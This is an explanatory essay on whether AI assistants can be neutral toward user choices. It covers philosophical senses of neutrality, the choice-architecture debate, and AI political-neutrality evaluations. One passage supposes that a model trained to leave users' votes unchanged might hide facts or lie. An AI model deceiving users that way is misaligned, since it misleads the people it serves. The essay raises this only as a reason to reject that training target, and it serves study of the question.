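# Is Neutrality Toward User Choices a Coherent Goal for AI Assistants?

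## How an assistant shapes a choice and what "neutral" can mean

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in everyday language, usually by running a large language model (a system trained on a large amount of text to produce more of it). People ask assistants to compare products, summarize the news and advise them on what to do next, and the answers can change what they choose. Neutrality toward user choices is the goal of giving this help without steering anyone toward a particular option. Some critics think this goal is incoherent because every answer has to take some form, and every form steers users toward some option. Whether they are right depends largely on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have argued for half a century about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life, and have worked out several of the possible meanings.

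### Where the assistant has to decide

Someone planning a trip asks an assistant for a hotel. Hotel A is cheaper but further out, hotel B is central but more expensive, and both fit the request. The user hasn't specified which hotels to include, how many to list, which to put first, or how to describe each one, so the assistant has to decide.

An assistant summarising news makes the same decisions, but the reader sees no list and may not notice them. A summary of a rail strike can open with the wage claim or with the stranded passengers. It can give the union's account of the last offer, the employer's, or both, and it can include or leave out how the previous strike turned out. When an assistant suggests an action, the user doesn't see most of the alternatives. A tenant who asks what to do about a leaking roof and gets a polite draft letter to the landlord may never think of calling a housing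 inspector.

An assistant can also steer a user before it answers. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes asking an assistant for a restaurant and being asked whether he wants meat or fish, whether he prefers somewhere elegant or informal, and what his budget is. Each question is reasonable, but together they narrow the options before the user has seen any. Banchio also notes that this steering is limited, because the user still makes the final choice and the assistant has incomplete information about what the user likes.

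Researchers call the way options are presented *choice architecture*. It includes the options' order and wording, the defaults, and what is left out. A *default* is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. If an assistant will book hotel A unless the user objects, A is the default. A *frame* is a feature of the presentation that can change a choice without changing the options. For example, "a quiet district" and "outside the centre" may describe the same street. Even a bare fact can work as a frame. In an example from *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and an assistant that avoids the question by stating the current share may seem to endorse that share. A *position effect* is a change in how often people choose an option that comes only from its place in a list, as when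 more users book hotel A if it is listed first rather than second and nothing else differs.

### Effect, aim and procedure

The political theorist Alan Patten shows in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) that one can look for neutrality in the intention behind a policy, in its content, or in its consequences. He writes about states, but the distinction applies to assistants with little change.

*Neutrality of effect* means that the assistant leaves people's choices as they would have been without its influence. If the traveller would have booked B anyway, they still book B. This standard needs a *baseline*, a situation without the assistant's influence for comparison, and the right baseline is not obvious for someone who came to the assistant because they knew no hotels in the city.

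*Neutrality of aim* means that the assistant does not try to move the user toward any option. For software, "trying" has to refer to something concrete, such as the operator's instructions or the objective developers used in training.

*Neutrality of procedure* means that the assistant applies the same rule to every option or view, for instance by always listing the cheapest hotel first. Patten calls something close to this neutrality of treatment, which equalises what a state puts in, whatever the results.

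An assistant can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it always sorts by price, and nobody chose that rule to favour anyone, its aim and procedure are both neutral. But if some users take the first hotel listed, A gains bookings, and neutrality of effect fails. In a similar example from Patten, a local authority opens a field to every team sport on equal terms, in a town with many softball players and a handful of cricketers. Softball flourishes, but the cricketers never manage to play a match.

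Suppose instead that the operator earns a higher commission from B and adopts the rule "most central first" because it puts B on top. The program still applies the same rule to every hotel, but the operator chose it to sell B.

The aim can also be neutral even when the procedure is not. A model may have learned from its training text to describe central hotels at length and suburban ones in a line. It would then treat the two hotels unequally, even though nobody meant to promote B. Patten gives the example of an established church. Legislators with no opinion on whether the majority religion is true might establish it to make the state look more legitimate. They aren't trying to favour one faith over another, but most people would still call the policy non-neutral. Unequal treatment also need not have any effect. For example, a traveller who can only afford the cheaper room will book A however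 long the description of B is.

An operator that wants equal effects may have to give up equal treatment. Since being listed first attracts bookings, the operator could write a longer entry for the second hotel to compensate. Patten's philanthropist faces the same choice between giving two projects equal sums and giving them whatever sums will make them equally successful.

Shuffling the list evens out the position effect over many users, though each user still sees one order. But a random order does not prove a neutral aim, because an operator that wants to steer users also has reasons to randomise. Banchio and colleagues at Stanford and Reddit found that an algorithm that always follows the same logic is a fragile way to persuade, because a fixed pattern works on some users and fails on the rest.

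*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) attributes to the philosopher John Rawls the view that no one can satisfy all three standards together, and that neutrality of effect is "undoubtedly impossible" because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate. This claim concerns institutions that influence a whole society over years. It is too strong for a single booking, since the traveller on a tight budget ends up in A under any ordering, including one produced by an even-handed rule. The impossibility matters when an assistant answers millions of people, because some of them have no settled preference and the order helps determine what they choose.

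The standards also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Effect and aim are both hard to judge because, as Fisher and colleagues observe, the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent. Procedure is easier to check, since an auditor can swap the hotels' names and see whether the answer changes. But this test can't show whether the rule was the right one to apply, because "cheapest first" and "most central first" both pass it. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) offers a way to choose between rules by treating neutrality as relative to what a system is for. On this view, a search engine is neutral only if nothing but relevance affects its ranking. This largely settles the rule if the traveller asked for somewhere cheap, but it helps little if they just asked for a hotel.

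### Montefiore and Raz on helping and hindering

The philosopher Alan Montefiore (1975), in a volume on universities and their political commitments, used a definition based on effects, in which being neutral means helping or hindering the parties equally. In the hotel case, the parties are A and B, rivals for one booking.

Montefiore saw that neutrality could look strange from the losing side. In his example, two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally, so his neutrality amounts to letting that child win. An assistant that gives equal space to a famous hotel with thousands of reviews and to an unknown guesthouse is in the father's position.

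Joseph Raz took up the example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which became a standard source for critics of the neutral state. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts his conclusion that neutrality and fairness are different things, and that it is sometimes unfair to be neutral. The point is stronger for assistants because the user is not one of the competing parties. If B has bedbugs, helping A and B equally does not help the traveller.

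Raz also gave a stricter definition, calling neutrality in its primary sense "principled neutrality": an agent helps or hinders the parties equally and does so *because* the effect is equal. An agent whose conduct just happens to affect the parties equally is neutral only as a by-product, as when an assistant omits both hotels because its search tool crashed. Principled neutrality requires both the aim and the effect, so it is harder to achieve than either alone.

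Raz also distinguishes two versions of neutrality by how much they cover. The modest version covers only people's chances of carrying out the idea of the good life they already hold, while the ambitious version also covers the likelihood that they will adopt one such idea rather than another. In the hotel request, an assistant that met the modest version would serve bargain-hunters and lovers of city centres equally well. To meet the ambitious version, it would also need to have no influence on which of the two an undecided traveller becomes. Wojciech Sadurski, a legal philosopher who defended liberal neutrality against Raz, thought the modest version realistic and the ambitious one both impossible and unnecessary. Iwasa doubts even the modest one.

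Much of the dispute concerns inaction. Uruguay had no commercial ties with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but it could have supplied both with a commodity that only one of them lacked. If failing to supply it counts as hindering the side in need, Uruguay could be neutral only by starting to trade, which would ordinarily be understood as breaking its neutrality. Iwasa takes the case to show that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral. Sadurski replied that the warring parties had rational expectations about who would supply them, and that these expectations determine what counts as a hindrance. Iwasa answers that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions, even in the same circumstances. The underlying problem is which baseline to use. Iwasa quotes the argument in Raz's book that different baselines always exist, that they lead to conflicting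 verdicts on whether someone acted neutrally, and that there are "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others".

### Neutrality in degrees

One response to these problems is to aim for approximate neutrality. Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and build on it with eight techniques for approximating political neutrality, from refusing to answer to presenting every reasonable viewpoint. Iwasa reads the same book by Raz as denying that anyone can even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. The two readings can be reconciled. People who agree on a baseline and a measure of help can tell that some conduct departs further from equality than other conduct, but people who dispute the baseline will also dispute how far conduct departs from it.

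Iwasa adds a numerical example. Suppose two citizens want some measurable good in amounts of –4 and 6. A state that provides 1 is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could make the distances nearly equal in proportion by providing an absurd amount, such as 1,000, but nobody wants that. An assistant could similarly get closer to neutral by refusing every question, but then it would help no one. According to Dai and Xiao, refusal scored 100% for safety in the tests by Fisher and colleagues but did poorly on utility.

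People who test assistants for neutrality now mostly accept an approximation, and they have no single scale for measuring it. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers about the news, argues that neutrality depends on context and can't be captured by one number, so its procedure ends in a yes-or-no verdict of "approximate neutrality". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how senior experts arrived at that procedure. They first sort each question by type and then apply the standards for that type, because they think neutrality has to be judged from the question and answer together. For example, a one-sided answer may be appropriate when a user asks for the case against a policy, but not when the user asks for an overview.

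### What neutrality would be for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* remark that philosophers who defend a neutral state generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though the notes also cite an argument that they do so too quickly. Patten sets it aside because it would condemn nearly everything. Even basic liberties put dull and unpopular ways of living at a disadvantage, since these might have kept more followers under a regime that stopped people from leaving them. But Patten finds neutrality of aim too lenient, because it would allow an established church. These two objections are the case for looking at treatment instead.

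An older objection, if it succeeded, would defeat every version of neutrality. Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes with approval, argued that neutrality has no neutral justification, because whoever recommends it is already promoting one conception of politics over its rivals. This is true, but the objection is weaker than it seems. Patten points out that parties often stay neutral for reasons that are not neutral, as the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. An assistant's developer can likewise want neutrality for the sake of users' autonomy or public trust without pretending that these values are beyond dispute. According to *Neutrality, Political*, a reference entry on the principle, the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact depends on such deeper values.

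The two questions are therefore which of these senses of neutrality is coherent and which is worth aiming at, and there are four competing views. According to the inevitability argument, every presentation influences choice, as when a cafeteria has to put some dish first, so designers may or should pick the best influence. Defenders of neutral rules think an assistant can still be even-handed in what it does. For example, it can give the answer that *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) recommends, which is the one that opposing sides approve of as equally as possible without needless loss to either. Defenders of disclosure accept influence as long as the assistant tells the user that it is present, what it favours or why. Under the endorsement standard, influence is acceptable if the user would approve of it on reflection.

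## The view that no default is neutral

The best-known case against neutrality was first made about choices such as how to arrange a cafeteria or enroll employees in a pension plan. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein presented it in two 2003 papers, the short *Libertarian Paternalism* and the longer *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, and again in their book *Nudge* (2008). They argued that employers and governments often cannot avoid influencing people's choices, and they called the position of economists who wanted those choices left alone "incoherent". Critics of neutral assistants argue much the same, so it matters how much the original argument proves.

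### The cafeteria director

Sunstein and Thaler imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put something there. She could arrange the food to leave customers best off, arrange it at random, arrange it to make them as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. In *Nudge*, the director is Carolyn, who runs food services for a large school system and could also arrange the food for profit.

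All of these policies change what people eat, because the position of any dish affects how much of it they take. In Thaler, Sunstein and Balz's version in *Choice Architecture*, children eat more of the dishes at the beginning or end of the line than of those in the middle, and more of what sits at eye level. If the fruit comes first, some children who would have taken cake take fruit. Even if Carolyn orders the dishes at random, one of them has to come first, and children will eat more of it.

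A cafeteria director cannot always stay neutral by giving customers what they would choose on their own, because many customers have no firm ranking of apples and brownies before they see the display. If the display determines which one they take, the director has no earlier choice to copy. Sunstein and Thaler limit this claim to a range of options. No presentation would get most workers to put 99 percent of their income into savings, but among the plausible savings rates, many workers would prefer a different rate if they had started from a different default.

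Defaults raise the same problem, and they show why doing nothing doesn't avoid it. When a change in tax law let employees pay for parking out of pre-tax income, the University of Chicago could switch everyone to this cheaper arrangement unless they objected, or wait for each employee to return a form. Parking cost as much as $1,200 a year and the form took almost no effort, so under standard economic theory the default should make no difference. Sunstein and Thaler, who both worked there, suspected that if the university had required the form, many professors, probably including themselves, would have lost it and kept paying more.

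People may stick with a default because they read it as advice about what sensible people do, or because they put off the paperwork needed to change it. They also tend to value a thing more when it is already theirs, and some have no preference strong enough to override the default. An employer could avoid setting a default by requiring everyone to choose, but that requirement also changes how many people enrol in a pension plan, and it imposes a decision on people who would rather not make one.

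In steps, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who offers people a choice has to present it in some way.
2. On many matters some people have no settled preference, so what they choose will depend on the presentation.
3. The designer therefore cannot avoid influencing what people choose.
4. Some of these influences leave people better off than others, and the designer can often tell which.
5. A designer who must exert some influence, and who closes off no options, does better to exert a helpful one than a random or harmful one.
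6. So the designer should choose the presentation that leaves people better off.

The first three steps describe the situation, and the fifth brings in a value. Thaler and Sunstein defend the fifth step mainly by elimination. They ask whether anyone would advocate arranging the food at random or to make customers fatter, and whether many people would object to putting fruit before desserts in an elementary school if the children then ate more apples and fewer Twinkies. But their list of alternatives is incomplete. A director who puts the heaviest trays nearest the kitchen is neither choosing at random nor trying to change anyone's diet. Similarly, an assistant that lists the cheapest hotel first because the user asked for price order is neither choosing at random nor trying to steer the user.

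### Four claims about what is inevitable

The philosophers Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, object that the argument's proponents switch between claims about what is inevitable: influence, choice architecture, nudging or paternalism.

Paternalism is the easiest to avoid. Both 2003 papers define a policy as paternalistic if it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. By that definition, a director who arranges food for profit is not paternalistic. Yet Thaler and Sunstein conclude that "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices", is often unavoidable, which drops the aim from the definition. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff objected in 2012 that a government does not act paternalistically in that respect if it decides it should not try to improve people's welfare through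 the design of their choices. Sunstein later wrote more cautiously, and in lectures at Yale in 2012 he discussed cases "where paternalism is optional".

A *nudge*, in the book's definition, changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly altering economic incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Ivanković and Moles observe that Carolyn could therefore avoid nudging by, for instance, moving the desserts so far away that fetching one becomes a real burden. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, give a more useful reason to think nudging is avoidable. They treat a nudge as an intervention meant to steer people, and a designer can sometimes refrain from intervening. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, still tells opponents that some choice architecture is inevitable "and it will nudge",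 adding that no website lacks a design. He is right that every website has a design, but this makes nudging inevitable only if a design can nudge people without being meant to steer them.

Influence is inevitable, at least across a group of people. Ivanković and Moles call this true but trivial, since opponents of nudging accept it too. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell disagreed, arguing that people can overcome such influences and that asking them to give reasons for their choices can weaken the effect of a frame. Ivanković and Moles reply with the example of a student called Jeff. Carolyn puts up posters warning students about how the cafeteria layout affects them, and her staff ask them to think about why they want a dish. Jeff pays attention for a while, but then exams and his social life distract him and the layout starts to influence him again. People have too little attention to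 reflect on every choice. An assistant that asked users to justify themselves before every list would probably fail for the same reason.

Some presentations still influence people less than others. Patients agree to an operation more readily when they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive five years later than when they hear that 10 percent are dead, and the wording affects doctors too. An assistant can give both figures, though one still has to come first. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff note that a designer can sometimes make a presentation neutral, and that greater neutrality might be a policy goal in itself.

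Whether choice architecture is inevitable depends on how broadly one uses the term. If it means any way of presenting options, as it has here so far, it is as inevitable as influence. Ivanković and Moles use it only for arrangements that someone has modified knowing how they will affect behaviour. In this narrower sense, choice architecture is often avoidable, because a person who knows nothing about behaviour can still lay out a cafeteria. Ivanković and Moles think it becomes unavoidable only when the designer knows enough about behaviour.

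### Influence without steering

The main objection is that influence is unavoidable but deliberate steering is not. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch make it in a 2010 essay, *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They grant that the location of dishes would affect some of Carolyn's students however she arranged the food, and that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. But they hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even when an unplanned arrangement would have influenced people just as strongly.

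One example compares two ways of getting employees to save. An employer who sets up a voluntary retirement plan gives employees a new option, and the plan works mainly because the option exists. An employer who sets a default because she knows her employees will not get round to changing it relies on that weakness. The employees may save the same amount in both cases, but with the default, their savings reflect the employer's tactics as well as their own judgment.

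Hausman and Welch also anticipate the reply that all persuasion works partly by irrational means. A speaker may think her argument won people over when it was her soft smile or air of authority. Hausman and Welch accept this but still see an important difference between trying to persuade someone with facts and valid arguments and trying to exploit their inattention. They find exploitation in some ways more troubling than open force. A driver who resents the seat-belt law still decides to buckle up, whereas someone who brushes their teeth because of a hypothetical subliminal message on television has lost some control over their own evaluations.

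Grüne-Yanoff concludes that governments can choose not to nudge and so avoid a morally suspect relationship with their citizens. The objection applies to the fifth step, which compares influences only by their results. An operator that lists central hotels first to sell hotel B may get the same bookings as one that does so because users asked for somewhere central, and B may suit most travellers. But on Hausman and Welch's view, only the first operator imposes its will on users. Political theorists call this alien control. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, thinks governments can avoid it if their nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control.

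### Carolyn, Naïve Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles think the distinction between influence and steering no longer holds once the designer knows enough about how each arrangement affects people's choices. In their example, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict roughly what customers will take under every arrangement of the food, including the existing one. When a customer accuses her of manipulating him, she answers that she had to pick some arrangement and would have known the likely effect of any she picked.

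Naïve Bill has spent one week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effect of only one arrangement. If he uses it, the customer's complaint is fair, because Bill could have laid out the food without testing his new trick.

Carolyn and Bill both control the cafeteria, since either can move the trays. To control the *effects* on customers, a manager must also be able to predict them. Bill controls the effects only when he uses his trick, so he can avoid controlling them, while Carolyn controls them whatever she does. Ivanković and Moles conclude that a designer who can reliably predict the results of all the available arrangements, including the current one, inevitably controls those results, so it makes little moral difference whether she changes the arrangement or keeps it.

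They extend the story to test this. Protesters get Carolyn sacked, and the remaining staff, who don't know how layout affects choices, happen to reproduce hers almost exactly. The cafeteria then hires James, who knows as much as Carolyn did. He sees what the layout does and is happy to leave it alone. The customer seems to have as much or as little reason to complain about James as about Carolyn, even though James changed nothing.

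This takes only modest knowledge. Carolyn needs a "fairly good idea" of the effects, but she may sometimes be wrong and needn't quantify her predictions. When she wants a community of meat-eaters to try a vegan dish, for example, she puts it in the second most prominent spot, because customers might notice the most prominent one and resist. Her knowledge is also about groups. A casino designer can arrange things so that most gamblers leave with less money than they brought, without knowing whether any particular person will pull the lever. But Carolyn must also know the effects of the alternative arrangements. Ivanković and Moles imagine a manager called Bridget who can predict the effects of several arrangements and knows nothing about the rest. Bridget doesn't know enough, because she can still choose an arrangement without controlling its effects.

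The case of James is persuasive about acts and omissions. If a manager wants a certain result, it is hard to see why leaving a tray where it is should be better than moving it there. The case is less persuasive about aims, which Hausman and Welch objected to. James is pleased with the layout's effect. Another manager who knew just as much might leave the layout alone because changing it would take all morning, and he would not be trying to steer anyone.

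Ivanković and Moles reply that the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it matters less when the effect is reasonably certain. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people often judged a foreseen harm much as they would an intended one. They acknowledge that people in those experiments usually did not judge foreseen benefits as they would intended ones, and a healthier lunch is a benefit. They leave open how much intention matters and put the burden of proof on those who think intention affects what is permissible.

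They make a stronger case that a designer is accountable for the effects she foresees. Suppose a manager could give the best spot to iron-fortified food, which would help most customers but could seriously harm those with hemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up in the body. If she knows this, she can't excuse the harm by saying she was thinking only of the majority, or of how the counter looked.

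Critics could still try to avoid having a knowledgeable designer by keeping behavioural experts out of such jobs or by randomising the layout. Ivanković and Moles concede that this would sometimes work. But they doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on experts as knowledge of behaviour spreads, and they think removing knowledgeable designers would often leave people exposed to their own weaknesses or to companies that exploit them.

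### Whether intention makes the difference

Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, defends intentional steering against the objection that a designer who steers people substitutes her judgment for theirs. Pedersen replies that the designer will contribute to their choices anyway, and that whether she wants to contribute to a given kind of behaviour is often within her own "legitimate sphere of control". On this view, a cafeteria director who would rather not help to sell doughnuts is making a decision about her own conduct, and the customers still decide what to eat.

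This argument works best when the designer is entitled to choose the arrangement. A shopkeeper may decide what to put in the window, and customers know that the shopkeeper chose it. When a traveller asks an assistant for a hotel, the assistant draws up the list on the traveller's behalf, and it is less clear that the developer may use the list to express a view about how people should travel. Pedersen's argument would give more latitude to a developer that openly offers an assistant for low-carbon holidays, for example, because users would know what kind of help they were getting.

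A related defence of nudging holds that a nudge only swaps one influence for another. Douglas sets out its two premises in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*: a nudge exerts only influences of a kind that would have been present without it, and an intervention that exerts only such influences does not wrong the people it affects. By this reasoning, a cafeteria that puts the healthiest food at eye level wrongs nobody, because some food was always going to be there.

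Douglas then describes a university cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air to give customers a mild desire for flavours common in vegetables. Most people would find this worse than rearranging the shelves. But chemicals in our bodies and surroundings, such as the hormones that regulate thirst and the salt in a meal, always affect what we want, so the spray replaces one set of chemical influences with another. The new influence is intentional and probably pushes in a different direction from the old one, but the same is true of most nudges. Someone who dismisses those differences when defending the rearranged shelves can't rely on them to condemn the spray.

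Defenders of nudging might object that a drug would influence people more strongly than the arrangement of a shelf does. Douglas answers that a drug could be weak, and that nudges too can be somewhat stronger than the influences they replace. Douglas thinks the most promising reply is that the spray interferes with people's bodies, but doubts that this is enough, because philosophers usually derive the right to bodily integrity from a deeper right to run one's own life, which critics say nudges also infringe. That leaves defenders with unattractive options. They can accept the spray, admit that some ordinary nudges wrong people, find a better way to distinguish the two, or insist on the difference without explaining it.

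Douglas's problem is harder to escape for assistants, because they don't touch anyone's body. A developer might adjust an assistant's tone until users are as likely as possible to accept its first suggestion. Every reply has some tone, and any tone has some effect, so the developer could claim to have only replaced one influence with another of the same kind. If that excuse is acceptable for the order of a list, it seems to be acceptable for tone too. The natural objection is that the developer's purpose matters, as Hausman and Welch say. Ivanković and Moles can't easily make this objection, because they hold that in their cases permissibility depends only on the content of an influence, meaning the direction in which it pushes people.

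### Which assistants meet the prediction condition

Ivanković and Moles mention AI once, in a footnote suggesting that it might eliminate the role of choice architect in the distant future. Assistants have instead split the role between the model, which composes each answer, and the developer, who trains the model and writes its standing instructions. Because an answer doesn't exist until the model produces it, the situation resembles what Ivanković and Moles consider the strongest case for inevitability, in which a designer creates an environment from scratch and has no existing arrangement to leave alone.

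Their condition is easiest to meet when there are few possible arrangements and the same choice comes up often. With two hotels, a developer can list the cheaper one first for one large group of users and the more central one first for another, then compare the bookings. The developer then knows roughly how each of the two possible orders affects what users book. A developer can run the same kind of test on an assistant that completes a booking unless the user objects. In both cases the developer is then in Carolyn's position, and can't say that it merely had to put something first.

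A news summary is different because a model can describe a rail strike in countless ways, and a test of two opening sentences shows nothing about the others. A developer that has run a few such tests is closer to Bridget, or to Bill if it has run only one. It can still decline to use what it has learned, so if it chooses the opening that moves readers toward the union or the employer, it can't claim it had no alternative.

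One-off advice resembles the cafeteria case even less. The tenant with the leaking roof describes a particular landlord, lease and budget, and few other conversations will match. The developer may know that users tend to follow the first suggestion, but it does not know what that suggestion will be. The model itself might be able to predict how its advice will affect the tenant's choice, especially if it has access to earlier conversations with the same tenant. Ivanković and Moles think a doctor can be in Carolyn's position with a patient. They allow that an official without the expertise can be too, if she employs experts who make their knowledge available to her and follow her orders. A developer resembles that official only to the extent that it can find out what the model predicts and instruct the model how to use the prediction.

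A developer that can predict a default's average effect may still not foresee its effect on a particular user. A test might show that listing the central hotel first leaves most travellers more satisfied, while a few book it and then can't afford their meals. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff argue that almost any nudge will steer some people against their own preferences. The developer, like the manager with the iron-rich food, knows that such users exist but not who they are. This is a reason to ask about budgets before ranking the hotels. It also makes the developer's ability to predict the average effect a weak answer to a user who was steered wrongly.

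Carolyn's kind of control requires little knowledge, which limits how much the condition rewards developers for never running a test. Ivanković and Moles expect that even laypeople will sometimes come to understand an arrangement's effects after using it for a while. A developer that already suspects users favour the first hotel gains little by refusing to check.

### What the argument proves about neutrality

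The argument counts against neutrality of effect wherever some users have no settled preference. It does not rule out neutrality of aim, because someone can know what a default will do without choosing it for that reason. To rule out neutrality of aim, Ivanković and Moles would have to show that foreseeing an effect always amounts to aiming at it, and they do not go that far.

The argument also leaves procedural neutrality intact, because that kind of neutrality doesn't require equal results. But once a developer knows that a "most central first" rule reduces bookings at suburban hotels, it owes users a better reason for the rule than that some rule was necessary.

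The argument also leaves open which influence to choose. Ivanković and Moles say that their version gives no priority to welfare or any other goal. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff add that where no neutral arrangement exists, a designer might have better grounds for promoting the public good than the chooser's own good. Thaler and Sunstein do propose weighing costs and benefits where possible. Otherwise, they would adopt what most people would pick if asked explicitly, require people to decide, or use the default that the fewest people opt out of. They admit that the majority's choice may depend on the starting point, in which case using that choice to set the starting point is circular. An operator that puts the hotel paying the highest commission at the top of its list can also say, as truthfully as Carolyn, that some option had to come first.

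## The view that assistants can follow neutral rules

Many defenders of neutral assistants accept that every answer influences somebody. They defend neutrality as a rule of conduct that an assistant can apply in the same way to every side, even though the results will differ. Most of this work concerns politics, because users openly disagree about what a fair political answer is and the US government has started to demand one. Researchers therefore designed the rules for questions about abortion or gun control, and it isn't obvious how they would apply to someone choosing a hotel.

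### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues call political neutrality impossible but still recommend pursuing it. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They repeat philosophers' objections to a neutral state and argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position. They also point to technical obstacles, such as the opinions of the people who write a model's training text and rate its answers. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted answer.

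These arguments don't prove that neutrality is impossible. If the moderate view is a position too, an assistant shouldn't adopt it as a neutral compromise, but it can still describe the left-wing, moderate and right-wing views without adopting any of them. Random variation shows only that a developer can't guarantee neutrality in each answer. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge the view that a narrower neutrality, concerning how people justify political principles, may be possible for those who already accept values like tolerance.

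They judge each of their eight techniques on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for user agency, meaning the user's control and freedom to get the information they choose. The table lists the criteria on which they mark each technique down.

| Technique | What it involves | Falls short on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Clarity, user agency |
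| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating users and topics consistently | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Publishing a system's known biases | Safety, fairness |
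| Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Every technique credited with safety takes away some of the user's agency, so a developer has to decide how far to trust users with slanted or unreliable material before choosing one. Uniform neutrality has the fewest failings. Under it, someone who asks where to register to vote gets equally useful help in a liberal state and a conservative one. But a consistent assistant could still give everyone the same one-sided answer.

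Refusing a request also affects users. Fisher and colleagues point out that an assistant that declines to discuss a topic may keep members of a minority from learning their rights. If it declines requests from only one side, it is biased overall, even if every refusal is polite.

The researchers put questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024 or early 2025, to see which techniques each model used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable viewpoints in 99.3% of its replies. Llama took a side without saying so in 8.1% of its replies, and R1 did so in 20.8%. The researchers wanted direct answers on statements drawn from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude laid out several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. GPT-4o's strong result deserves some caution because the model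 also classified the replies, and a check by two people on small samples reached 75% agreement. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), the team's later summary of the work, reports that the open-source models among the ten tested showed more political bias overall.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, offers a single rule for choosing between answers. He first rejects neutrality of effect as a target. A developer could train a model so that talking to it did not change how people intended to vote, but the training would penalise every change of mind, including those caused by good evidence. The model might then hide facts or lie to keep users from changing their minds.

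Stray's alternative is *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial question, the assistant should give the answer that an equal share of each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that share as large as possible. Suppose 80% of one side and 40% of the other call answer X fair, 60% of each side call answer Y fair, and 30% of each side call answer Z fair. The rule picks Y. X has the same average approval as Y, but the two sides differ by 40 points. Z has equal approval from both sides, but less than Y.

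Stray and colleagues later made the rule exact in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They first discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores, the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. In the example, the first step eliminates Z, and the second selects Y over X. A fourth answer with 64% and 61% approval would eliminate Y in the first step and win in the second, even though the two sides' scores are not exactly equal.

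The rule can greatly reduce one side's approval for a small gain on the other. Suppose 90% of one side and 60% of the other approve of one answer, while 61% of each side approve of a second. The rule selects the second, which lowers approval by 29 points on one side and raises it by one point on the other.

To find out how high equal approval can go, the researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 issues. Five models answered questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. GPT 5.4 also wrote one-sided answers and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side. The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other type won on more than 15%. Conservatives gave it 0.68 and liberals gave it 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people gave answers written for their own side about 0.75.

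The models' ordinary answers did less well. GPT's scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, and those of Claude, Gemini and Llama also leaned liberal. Grok's scores were almost equal, 0.61 and 0.60, but its answers reached the frontier on only one issue in 20 because, like answer Z, they usually pleased both sides less than other answers did.

Balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10% on average, but some drops were large. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the balanced answer instead of their own side's. However, agreement that an answer was "fair" fell by no more than 2% on average, so many people who would have preferred their own side's answer still accepted the balanced one as fair.

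An answer that both sides approve of equally can still change opinions, and it might move most undecided readers toward the same side. Stray accepts this because he wants people to be able to change their minds after seeing each side's best arguments.

### Sides and settled facts

Someone has to decide what the sides are before a rule can balance them. The Berkeley researchers picked a survey question for each issue, such as whether abortion should be legal, and sorted people by their answers. This avoids treating every dispute as liberals against conservatives, and their data support the choice, since opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main left-right division. But the method leaves out people who think the researchers picked the wrong question.

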